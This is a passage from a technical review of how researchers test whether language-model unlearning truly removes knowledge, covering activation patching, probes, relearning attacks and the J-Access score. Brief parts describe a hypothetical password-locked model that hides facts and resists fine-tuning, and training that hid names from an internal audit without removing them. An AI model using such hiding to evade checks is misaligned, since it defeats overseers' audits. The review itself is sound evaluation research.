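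An experiment on image classifiers shows how misleading such recoveries can be. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues made classifiers forget one class of picture, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to find the features specific to birds. They then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their original values, multiplying the difference by ten. With seven of the 11 approximate unlearning methods, the classifier again recognised more than 80% of the birds. But the same procedure also raised the accuracy on birds of a classifier fine-tuned without any bird pictures, from 0% to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on the layer.

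Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which all the classifiers shared and from which the retrained one had probably learned what birds look like. The patch itself may also have supplied the information. Either way, an unlearned model must recover more than a retrained reference does before the recovery shows that it kept anything, and Hong and colleagues had no such reference.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

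Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, included the reference in the measurement and reversed the direction of the patch. Their Unlearning Depth Score copies activations from the unlearned model into the original one. The original model can still turn the right activations into the right answer, so if it gives that answer after the patch, the unlearned model's activations must have contained the information needed to produce it.

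For each forget question, the researchers mark the part of the answer that states the fact, such as "historical fiction" in a sentence about an author's genre. They give the original model the question with the correct answer and record the log probability $s_t^{full}$ of each marked token $t$. The measurement then has two stages.

In the baseline stage, they run the retrained reference on the same text. They take its activations at layer $l$, at the positions from which the model predicts the marked tokens, and paste them into the original model at the same layer and positions. The original model's remaining layers then run as usual. If the marked part has $T$ tokens and $s_{t,l}^{S1}$ is the log probability after the patch, the average drop is

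$$\Delta^{S1}_{l} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t^{full}-s_{t,l}^{S1}\big).$$

A large drop means that the original model has information about the answer at layer $l$ that the reference lacks. The remaining steps use only layers where the drop is greater than 0.05.

The second stage repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model, which gives a drop $\Delta^{S2}_l$. If unlearning erased the fact, this drop should be about as large as the baseline. If the fact is intact, the drop should be close to zero. The ratio of the two, limited to the range from 0 to 1, measures erasure at one layer:

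$$r_l = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta^{S2}_l}{\Delta^{S1}_l}\right)\right).$$

The score for the question averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger baseline drop:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{S1}_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{S1}_l}.$$

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference. A model's overall score is the average over the forget questions.

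Lee, Kim and Jo give the figures for the "historical fiction" question in a 16-layer model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. They list every second layer:

| Layer | Baseline drop | Drop with unlearned model | Ratio | Baseline × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.299 |
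| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.436 |
| Total | 4.249 | | | 0.862 |

Dividing 0.862 by 4.249 gives 0.20, and the calculation with all the layers gives 0.209. About four-fifths of the difference between the original model and the reference therefore remained in the unlearned model, although it had learned to answer "I don't know".

An older technique, the logit lens, gave the opposite result. It sends a layer's activations straight to the model's final output step and checks whether the answer appears. With the same scoring method, it measured erasure at 0.80. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the output step could not decode it directly, but the layers in between could still turn it into the right answer.

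### How well the depth score works

To validate the score, Lee, Kim and Jo took models trained without a known share of the forget set and treated them as if they were unlearned models. The forget set is the 400 TOFU questions about 20 of the imaginary authors.

| Share of the forget set never seen | Score, 1B model | Score, 3B model | Score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
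| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows are true by construction, because they compare the original model and the reference with themselves. The middle rows are a real test, and their scores follow the true shares closely. But these scores are averages over facts that a model had either seen in training or never seen, so they don't show that a score of 0.5 on a single question means half of that fact is gone.

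The researchers compared their score with 19 other metrics in two ways. The first comparison used 60 models, half of them trained with the forget set and half without it. A metric's accuracy was the probability that it would correctly rank a random pair, one model from each half. The depth score's accuracy was 0.971, compared with 0.947 for TOFU's truth ratio and 0.927 for the logit lens. A metric based on the overall similarity of activations reached only 0.648, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

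The researchers used the 150 unlearned models, which came from eight methods with varied settings, to compare how stable the metrics were. A good metric should hardly change when the researchers store a model's parameters less precisely, and after brief retraining on the forget set it should change about as much as it does for the reference. The depth score again came first, with 0.932 out of 1, and the truth ratio scored 0.379. The researchers scored each metric only on models that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness and that the metric itself classified as unlearned, so the set of models differed between metrics. All the models in these comparisons had 1 billion parameters and had learned about the TOFU authors through fine-tuning, so the ranking may not carry over to larger models or to facts from pretraining.

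A score of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it. The researchers used other criteria to choose the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, and only two of these passed that threshold. NPO scored 0.619 and gradient difference scored 0.515.

An average can also hide large differences between facts, so a researcher who unlearns one fact needs that fact's own score. One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" averaged 0.076 but scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" and so changes deeper layers. Alternatively, the reference may often guess yes-or-no answers correctly, which would make the baseline drop small and the ratio sensitive to small changes.

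A low score is strong evidence that the information survived. The original model could not have produced the answer from activations that lacked the information, unless its own remaining layers supplied it from the question, and the baseline stage guards against this. A high score is more ambiguous, because activations from a badly damaged model would also ruin the answer. The ratio stops at 1, so the score can't distinguish such damage from clean removal. The researchers recommend also checking the unlearned model's general abilities.

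The main limitation for measuring reliance is that the original model does the decoding. In the Maren example, a score of 0.2 on "Where was Maren born?" would show that the unlearned model's activations still contain the birthplace in a form the original model can use. It would not show that the unlearned model uses the birthplace to answer the question about the Arctic Circle, but it would be a good reason to distrust a null reading.

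The full score needs a retrained reference model, and a researcher who has one could often measure the behaviour directly in that model. A simpler score, which skips the baseline stage and averages the drops from the unlearned model, ranked the 150 models almost identically to the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994). The simpler score can help a researcher choose between unlearning settings, but it has no fixed value that indicates erasure.

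### Reading the forget set from activations

Linear probes offer a cheaper way to look inside a model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used them to estimate how much information about the forget set survives unlearning. For each text, let $Y$ record whether it belongs to the forget set, let $B$ be its activations in the original model and $U$ its activations in the unlearned one. The information that each set of activations carries about $Y$ splits into a part unique to that model and a part that both share:

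$$I(Y;B) = I_{unique}^{B} + I_{shared}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{unique}^{U} + I_{shared}.$$

Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge, and the part unique to the original model unlearned knowledge. They estimate the shared part by training one probe on each model's final layer to predict $Y$, with a penalty whenever the two probes' predictions differ. The better the probes can predict $Y$ while matching each other, the more information the two models share.

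For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the retrained reference had 0.002 bits of residual knowledge, while the model unlearned with gradient ascent had 0.41 bits. The results for four other methods appear below, beside the depth scores that Lee, Kim and Jo found for them. The models and settings differed, so only the order of the methods can be compared. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

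| Method | Residual knowledge in bits (lower is better) | Depth score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.739 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.667 |

The two techniques rank the first three methods in the same order but differ on RMU, which the audit ranks best. RMU scrambles activations by design, so a probe may fail on them even when the information is still there.

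The audit also measures something narrower than the term "residual knowledge" suggests, because its probes predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, not what the text states. Unlearning may itself detectably change how a model processes those texts, and a probe that picked up this change would raise the estimate even if every fact were gone. The near-zero result for the reference model is reassuring but a little surprising, because a probe might have detected that the model had seen the retained authors and not the others.

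Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound, because a more powerful decoder might recover information that their probes miss. If the probes succeed, the information is present, but neither success nor failure shows whether the model uses it. The padded model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed illustrates this.

### Neurons that hide a fact

If a fact is still present but the model no longer states it, something must be holding it back. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning one number in a layer's activations, contributes to the probability $P$ of the forgotten answer:

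$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A positive $A_i$ means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes the answer less likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive contributions. Hiding it would leave them in place and add negative ones.

The researchers tested five common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on facts about celebrities in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With most of the methods, the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. After unlearning with gradient difference, the new negative contributions appeared mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which words the model connects. The researchers called the neurons responsible for the negative contributions "spurious unlearning neurons".

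They also used the logit lens to compare how each layer scored the true answer and a random alternative. In a model that had never learned the fact, the true answer should score higher about half the time. After gradient difference, it scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Scoring the true answer lower this consistently requires information about which answer is true, so this is good evidence of suppression.

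Yang, Kim and colleagues then added a penalty that stops negative contributions from growing during unlearning. With it, positive contributions fell across many layers, the logit lens returned to about 50%, and fewer of the forgotten answers came back after brief retraining. RMU, the audit's best performer, had mixed results on TOFU. It reproduced the remaining forgotten answers more closely than any other method after retraining on part of the forget set, but least closely after retraining on unrelated instructions.

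The contribution formula is only a local approximation, and it has a bias that matters here. Since

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i} = P\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial h_i},$$

every contribution tends to shrink when the probability of the answer becomes small. Positive contributions may therefore fall without any erasure, which weakens the evidence that the penalty made unlearning remove the facts. The same bias would make negative contributions look smaller, so their growth under the ordinary methods is harder to explain away.

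This kind of suppression may apply only to certain questions. Neurons that block "Tromsø" as an answer may stay inactive on the Arctic question, where the expected answer is "yes".

### Does it help to change the right components?

Many unlearning methods train only part of a model, aiming to change the place where it stores the target information. FUR, the test of stated reasoning, updates only the matrices that hold the value vectors. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that unrestricted fine-tuning would mostly have changed other components. Restricting the update forces the change into the place where the fact is thought to be stored, but the change may still hide the fact there instead of removing it.

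Some evidence favours choosing carefully which components to change. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters recall which sport an athlete plays. Certain feed-forward layers, the lookup layers, attach the sport to the athlete's name, and later components extract it to form the answer. The researchers located the lookup layers by training probes on each layer and finding where accuracy rose sharply. They then trained the models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the lookup layers. For comparison, they changed components chosen by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that identifies the components that most affect the output.

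When the researchers edited the lookup layers, the change carried over to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy on the new answers was more than 40 percentage points higher than with any other choice of components. Probes read the original sport least well after these edits. When causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. Brief retraining also recovered less of the original information after the lookup edits. The probe result is partly circular, because the researchers had used probes to select the lookup layers, but the multiple-choice result isn't. Editing the lookup layers had a much smaller advantage when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once. Most of their tests also replaced a fact with a false one rather than only removing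 it.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled where the model stored the facts to be unlearned. They fine-tuned a model on TOFU's retained authors, then taught it the remaining authors by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then unlearned those remaining authors, updating the same vectors in one run and a different random 10% in another. They repeated this with four unlearning methods and two models, and measured how well each run balanced forgetting against retention.

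Updating the true location gave no detectable advantage, with every p-value above 0.3. This held even when the researchers trained each feed-forward block to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never seen the forgotten authors. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of parameters.

When the researchers updated the other vectors in this experiment, the vectors that stored the facts did not change. The unlearning must have worked by counteracting them, yet it scored as well on forgetting and retention as unlearning that updated the vectors storing the facts. Researchers therefore could not use scores based on outputs to determine where the change had happened or whether the stored facts were still there.

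For a later test, *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues trained models to store invented people's personal details in known sets of individual weights, so they could measure whether unlearning targeted those weights. SimNPO suppressed the email addresses it was meant to forget almost as well as an "oracle" method that changed only the weights known to store them. But SimNPO's changes hardly favoured those weights. When weights were ranked by how much they had changed, a randomly chosen storage weight ranked above a randomly chosen other weight only 51.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the oracle. After further training on other people's details, the oracle's models leaked the fewest forgotten addresses, but SimNPO held up equally well for phone and driving licence numbers.

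These results are compatible with those of Lee, Hwang and colleagues if location affects whether a fact is removed but not the model's outputs immediately afterwards. However, the studies also differ in other ways. The oracle trained on a retain set, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues deliberately avoided. The main comparison in *LACUNA* also did not include a run that changed only a random set of weights of the same size, so part of the oracle's advantage may come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. Both studies planted facts in randomly scattered locations, and ordinary training may distribute facts differently.

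The choice of layers also affects specificity. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) compared unlearning in different layers of a model that handles both images and text. Updating the feed-forward layers that causal tracing ranked highest produced substantial forgetting and kept most other knowledge. Updating random layers produced low scores on the forget set only when retention of other knowledge collapsed. Attention layers had also shown a strong peak in causal tracing, but updating them barely reduced the model's knowledge of the target. Causal tracing alone was therefore an unreliable guide to where unlearning would work, and experiments on different layers could give different results for the same fact.

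## Whether forgotten knowledge comes back

With probes and patches, researchers can find a fact only in the layers and forms they choose to examine. Further training depends less on that choice. If a model still holds a fact but no longer states it, a little fine-tuning may bring it back. The relearning test fine-tunes the model on other forgotten facts, because training on the fact itself would teach the answer again and prove nothing.

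### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the model's weights should look the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would have if the answer had been 1949. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

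$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

No one can calculate this for a real language model, so the test approximates it. Deeb and Roger gathered facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They applied unlearning to both sets, fine-tuned the model on T alone, and tested it on V. Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but T contains none of the answers to V.

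One of their datasets, Years, asks when events of the twentieth century happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain. Each run used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, all with four options, and most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B. The score compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model trained on T}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model trained on T}}.$$

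The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers) when unlearning lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not reduce recovery much. In one run, RMU lowered accuracy on retained questions to chance (25%), and the model still recovered the forgotten dates.

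Most of the knowledge survived, but the recovery rate slightly overstates how much, because guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The result was different for birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. This is close to the result expected from a model that never learned the birthdays, since such a model reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T. In an early version of the dataset, some names appeared twice with conflicting birthdays, and the facts seemed to come back. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, reported the error and warned that tests on synthetic facts taught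 by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. The warning applies to TOFU and much of the evidence built on it.

It isn't clear why the birthdays stayed forgotten. One commenter on Roger's post suggested that a model memorises random facts in isolation, so training on some of them can't revive the others. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated, but those did come back. Roger thinks it more likely that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so it is easy to undo.

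Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the unlearned facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on T brought it back to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test can still miss hidden facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some would not recover the rest.

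### Which forgetting is reversible

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classified unlearning by whether it damaged retained knowledge and whether relearning reversed it. After a single request to forget, the outcome was usually mild and reversible. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and relearning restored it to about 77%.

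In these single-request runs, the relearning data were the forget set itself, so some of the recovery may have been new learning. Xu and colleagues also tried retained text and unrelated text, and both restored performance more slowly than the forget set did. One would expect this difference if the model was partly learning the forget set again.

Long sequences of unlearning requests, up to 100 in a row, often ruined performance on everything. Fine-tuning sometimes restored both the forgotten and the retained knowledge, so a collapse in scores is poor evidence that the knowledge has gone. Xu and colleagues explain that small changes near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving the features in earlier layers intact. Forgetting was hardly ever both targeted and permanent, and they describe the one case they found as only "seemingly" irreversible.

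### Why harmless text can restore a forgotten fact

Fine-tuning can revive forgotten facts even when the new text has nothing to do with them. The earlier BLUR benchmark paper had concluded that text on a related topic revives them best. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noted that BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler, which can't have taught the model any trivia, revived forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

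The next experiment separated topic from form, using ten of TOFU's imaginary authors. The target questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the set about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, although they appeared in its text. A few updates on the set about different authors did restore names, even though that set included none of them.

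Yoon and colleagues attribute this to unlearning suppressing the wording of an answer more than the fact in it. They divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and the keywords that carry the fact, such as the name, and found that the template lost more probability during unlearning. Similar questions about other authors make the template likely again, and the model then produces the name. An efficacy score computed over the whole sentence would count the loss of the template as forgetting.

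The experiment doesn't completely isolate sentence form. The questions that brought the names back also asked for the same kind of fact, so they may have reversed a learned tendency not to give names, however the question was phrased. But the remedy Yoon and colleagues tested supports their explanation. They had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. Templates and names then lost probability at similar rates, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names returned. This method also did less damage to answers about retained authors, whose overlap with the correct answers was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning.

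### How far newer methods resist

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause of reversibility in the geometry of activations. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derived the share of a change along direction $k$ that relearning undoes in $T_r$ steps:

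$$\text{recovered share}_k \approx 1 - \exp\big(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r\big).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. When relearning has undone 90% of a change in one direction, it has undone about 21% of a change in a direction with a tenth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the other directions instead. They combined it with CIR, an existing technique that filters the gradients in a similar way, and with two base methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking alters the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions from Years. The original model scored 68.4% on these and 65.1% on MMLU, the general exam.

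| Method | Before relearning (%) | After relearning (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, and MLP Breaking with both additions reduces general ability only slightly. It's less certain that the dates have been removed from the model. According to the formula, enough steps would also reverse a change along a low-variance direction. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that relearning gradients along such directions average out, so an attacker could not reliably rebuild them even with unlimited training. In that case, the facts would still be in the model but hard to recover.

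The relearning test assumes that hidden knowledge is easy to bring back, which is less reliable when a method is built to resist relearning. Roger describes an extreme version, in which a model withholds facts unless the prompt contains a password and also resists fine-tuning. The test would wrongly indicate that the facts were no longer in the weights.

### When the test itself teaches

Accuracy can also recover because of patterns in the test questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each TOFU author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, then tested it on questions about different authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors, but its accuracy rose significantly. The questions evidently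 share patterns that help a model guess. Accuracy on a relearning test built from them would therefore rise even if the model had never known the answers.

Optimised prompts raise a similar worry. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers that such a prompt had elicited in an earlier study. The calculation shows only that the answers would fit. The prompt's designers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which could not have supplied the answers to more than a thousand others.

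Results also depend on how researchers score an answer. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models recovered when scored by the probability of the option's letter, but recovery was much weaker when they were scored by the probability of the option's text, especially after NPO. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes a related problem on the same benchmark. After an edit to the activations restored correct choices in two unlearned models, only 40 to 47% of the models' written explanations supported the restored answer. For answers that had been correct throughout, 60 to 63% did, so part of the mismatch between answers and explanations existed before the edit.

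Feng and colleagues recommend that tests put as little new information as possible into the model and cover the ways people will use it. A more direct way to account for new information is to give a retrained reference the same relearning. The reference's gain is new learning, so only the unlearned model's extra gain counts as recovery. Deeb and Roger's never-taught model served as this reference for birthdays. No such control is practical for the dates in Years, because it would require pretraining a language model without them.

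Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, applied the control to image generators. They trained unlearned models and a reference model, retrained without the forgotten content, on 20 forgotten pictures for 50 steps. They then divided the increase in forgotten content in the unlearned model's output by the increase in the reference's. For face generators that had unlearned men, the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53, so the unlearned models relearned faster than a model that had never seen men. For handwritten-digit generators that had unlearned the digit 1, the ratio was between 0.26 and 0.29 with the four methods that preserved image quality, so these relearned more slowly than the reference. Each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images.

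A model that simply lacked the digit should relearn it about as fast as the reference does, with a ratio near 1. Mandal and Gottwald interpret the digit result, a ratio of 0.3, as successful unlearning, but a ratio that low suggests that unlearning left an obstacle to learning the digit. Damage to the model can also lower the ratio. After plain gradient ascent, the ratio was zero and the generator could no longer draw any recognisable digits.

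The control does not settle every dispute. Another commenter on Roger's post imagined perfectly removing everything a model knows about Harry Potter. The removal might leave a gap so distinctive in shape that a little training would fill it correctly, faster than in a model that had never had the gap. Roger replied that someone could then extract the knowledge from the gap. He is right under Deeb and Roger's definition, because if the shape of the gap depends on the removed knowledge, the weights still carry information about it.

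### J-Access: predicting recovery from the inside

Relearning tests are slow, and it would be useful to know in advance which models will recover. In August 2026, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, introduced an internal score for this purpose, J-Access. It builds on the logit lens, which can miss information that unlearning has put into a different form. J-Access therefore converts a middle layer's activations with a matrix that approximates what the remaining layers do, and only then sends them to the output step:

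$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{T}}{\partial h_{\ell}}\right], \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(J_\ell h_\ell\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $h_T$ for those at a later target layer. The average is over ordinary text, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $z_\ell$ contains a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The audit gives the model questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without containing the name. It keeps only those for which the model's answer includes no part of the name. The author counts as accessible if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen middle-to-late layers and positions. If $A$ is the share of questions with an accessible author, the score is

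$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

If the author is accessible on 80% of questions in the original model, 20% in the retrained reference and 62% in the unlearned model, the score is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70. A score of 1 means the author is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means no more accessible than in the reference.

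Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly released models, made with eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them access was higher than in the reference, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0.69 overall, 1.00 for a method that trains models to say "I don't know", 0.88 for RMU, 0.62 for gradient difference and 0.00 for NPO. However, a low score can also come from damage to the model, and the audit did not exclude models that had lost their usefulness. Scores agreed fairly well with the Unlearning Depth Score (a rank correlation of −0.72, negative because a high depth score means more erasure).

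To test prediction, the researchers fine-tuned some of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about other forgotten authors. They gave the reference model the same training. An answer counted as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half of that level. Excess revival is the unlearned model's revival rate minus the reference model's.

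| What J-Access predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all models | 0.35 |
| The same, allowing for forgetting scores and general usefulness | 0.33 |
| The same, comparing only models made with one method | 0.45 |
| The same, with a version of the score that also counts words from the answers | 0.71 |
| Number of training steps before recovery | −0.70 |
| Excess revival, only models that had passed the behavioural forgetting test | 0.18 |

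The score helps predict whether forgotten knowledge will come back, and especially how quickly. The last row is less encouraging because it covers models that appear to have forgotten, and researchers most need predictions for those models.

J-Access failed to predict which individual facts would return. Given one fact that later revived and one that did not, it identified the revived fact 50.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A researcher who has unlearned a single fact therefore can't use the score to judge whether that fact is likely to return. The best alternative, the probability of the answer before relearning, was right 58.2% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share. If so, J-Access would measure how far the route is blocked, and the details of relearning would determine which facts return once it reopens.

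Song and colleagues then added an access penalty to the unlearning loss to test whether lowering the score would make forgetting more permanent. They ran each setting with three random seeds. The table compares the results with those for existing models whose depth scores had indicated deep or shallow unlearning.

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Share of answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
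| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |

The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, left the depth score almost unchanged, and made more answers come back. Training had hidden the names from the audit without removing what made them recoverable. The experiment doesn't show what a much larger reduction in J-Access would do. The researchers also report no usefulness score for the deep RMU model, whose perfect resistance may partly reflect damage. Even so, a researcher who tries many unlearning settings and keeps the one with the lowest internal score is also selecting for a low score, though less strongly than the penalty does, and should check the chosen model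 with a different test.

### Does suppression show reliance?

Unlearning can show what an answer relies on even when the knowledge survives in the model, as it often does. A person can find out which lights a fuse feeds by switching it off, without tearing out the wires. Similarly, if unlearning stops the model from retrieving Ilse Maren's birthplace, and the answer to the Arctic question changes while everything else stays the same, then the answer was using the birthplace. This is true even if later training could make the birthplace retrievable again.

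Reversibility can even help identify what caused the original change. If the birthplace and the Arctic answer return together after training on other people's birthplaces, permanent damage is a less likely cause. This is only supporting evidence, because further training can also repair damage. In the forum post on knowledge recovery, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised one unlearned model's MMLU score from 25% to 55% and also raised its score on the forgotten topic.

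The fuse argument depends on where unlearning blocks the knowledge. The next table uses the birthplace example and supposes that unlearning has stopped the model from naming Tromsø in each case. Before unlearning, the Arctic answer had a probability of 0.90. If that answer relied on the birthplace, its probability falls to 0.60 once the model can no longer access the birthplace.

| What unlearning blocks | Arctic answer, if it relied on the birthplace | Arctic answer, if it was a guess from the name |
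|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of the birthplace for every question | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Retrieval only for questions worded like the forget set | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The output of the word "Tromsø" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any answer about Maren | Refusal | Refusal |

Unlearning a fact can show whether a model relies on it or is guessing only if it blocks retrieval of the fact in general. If it blocks only certain wordings or one output word, the model's behaviour doesn't change in either case, and if it makes the model refuse, the behaviour changes in both. Blocking a word can also make a behaviour appear to rely on a fact when it doesn't. For example, if unlearning a botanist's birthplace blocks the word "Tromsø", the model couldn't answer which Norwegian city people call the gateway to the Arctic, and its knowledge of tourism would appear to rely on the botanist's birthplace.

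The evidence suggests that current methods produce the less useful kinds of block. Hong and colleagues restored most of the forgotten answers by repairing the last few layers, Xu and colleagues found intact features behind ruined outputs, and Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed templates more than names. The last result is a particular problem for measurement because researchers usually unlearn a fact in one form and test a behaviour that uses it in another, and a block tied to wording is weakest when the wording changes.

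Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $r$ be the probability that unlearning changes a behaviour that relies on the fact, and $s$ the probability that it changes one that doesn't. If reliance and its absence are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{reliance}\mid\text{change}) = \frac{r}{r+s}, \qquad P(\text{reliance}\mid\text{no change}) = \frac{1-r}{(1-r)+(1-s)}.$$

| Situation | $r$ | $s$ | Reliance after a change | Reliance after a null reading |
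|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block reaches the behaviour, few side effects | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| Block seldom reaches it, few side effects | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| Block seldom reaches it, many side effects | 0.30 | 0.22 | 58% | 47% |

The values of $r$ are invented. The 0.22 is the rate at which unlearning irrelevant sentences changed Llama-3-8B's answers in the control experiment on FUR. When side effects are rare, a change in behaviour is good evidence of reliance even if the block is unreliable, so suppression is enough for a positive result. Under the same conditions, a null result barely moves the estimate from its initial 50%, so after suppression it is almost no evidence against reliance unless the researcher can show that the block reached the behaviour.

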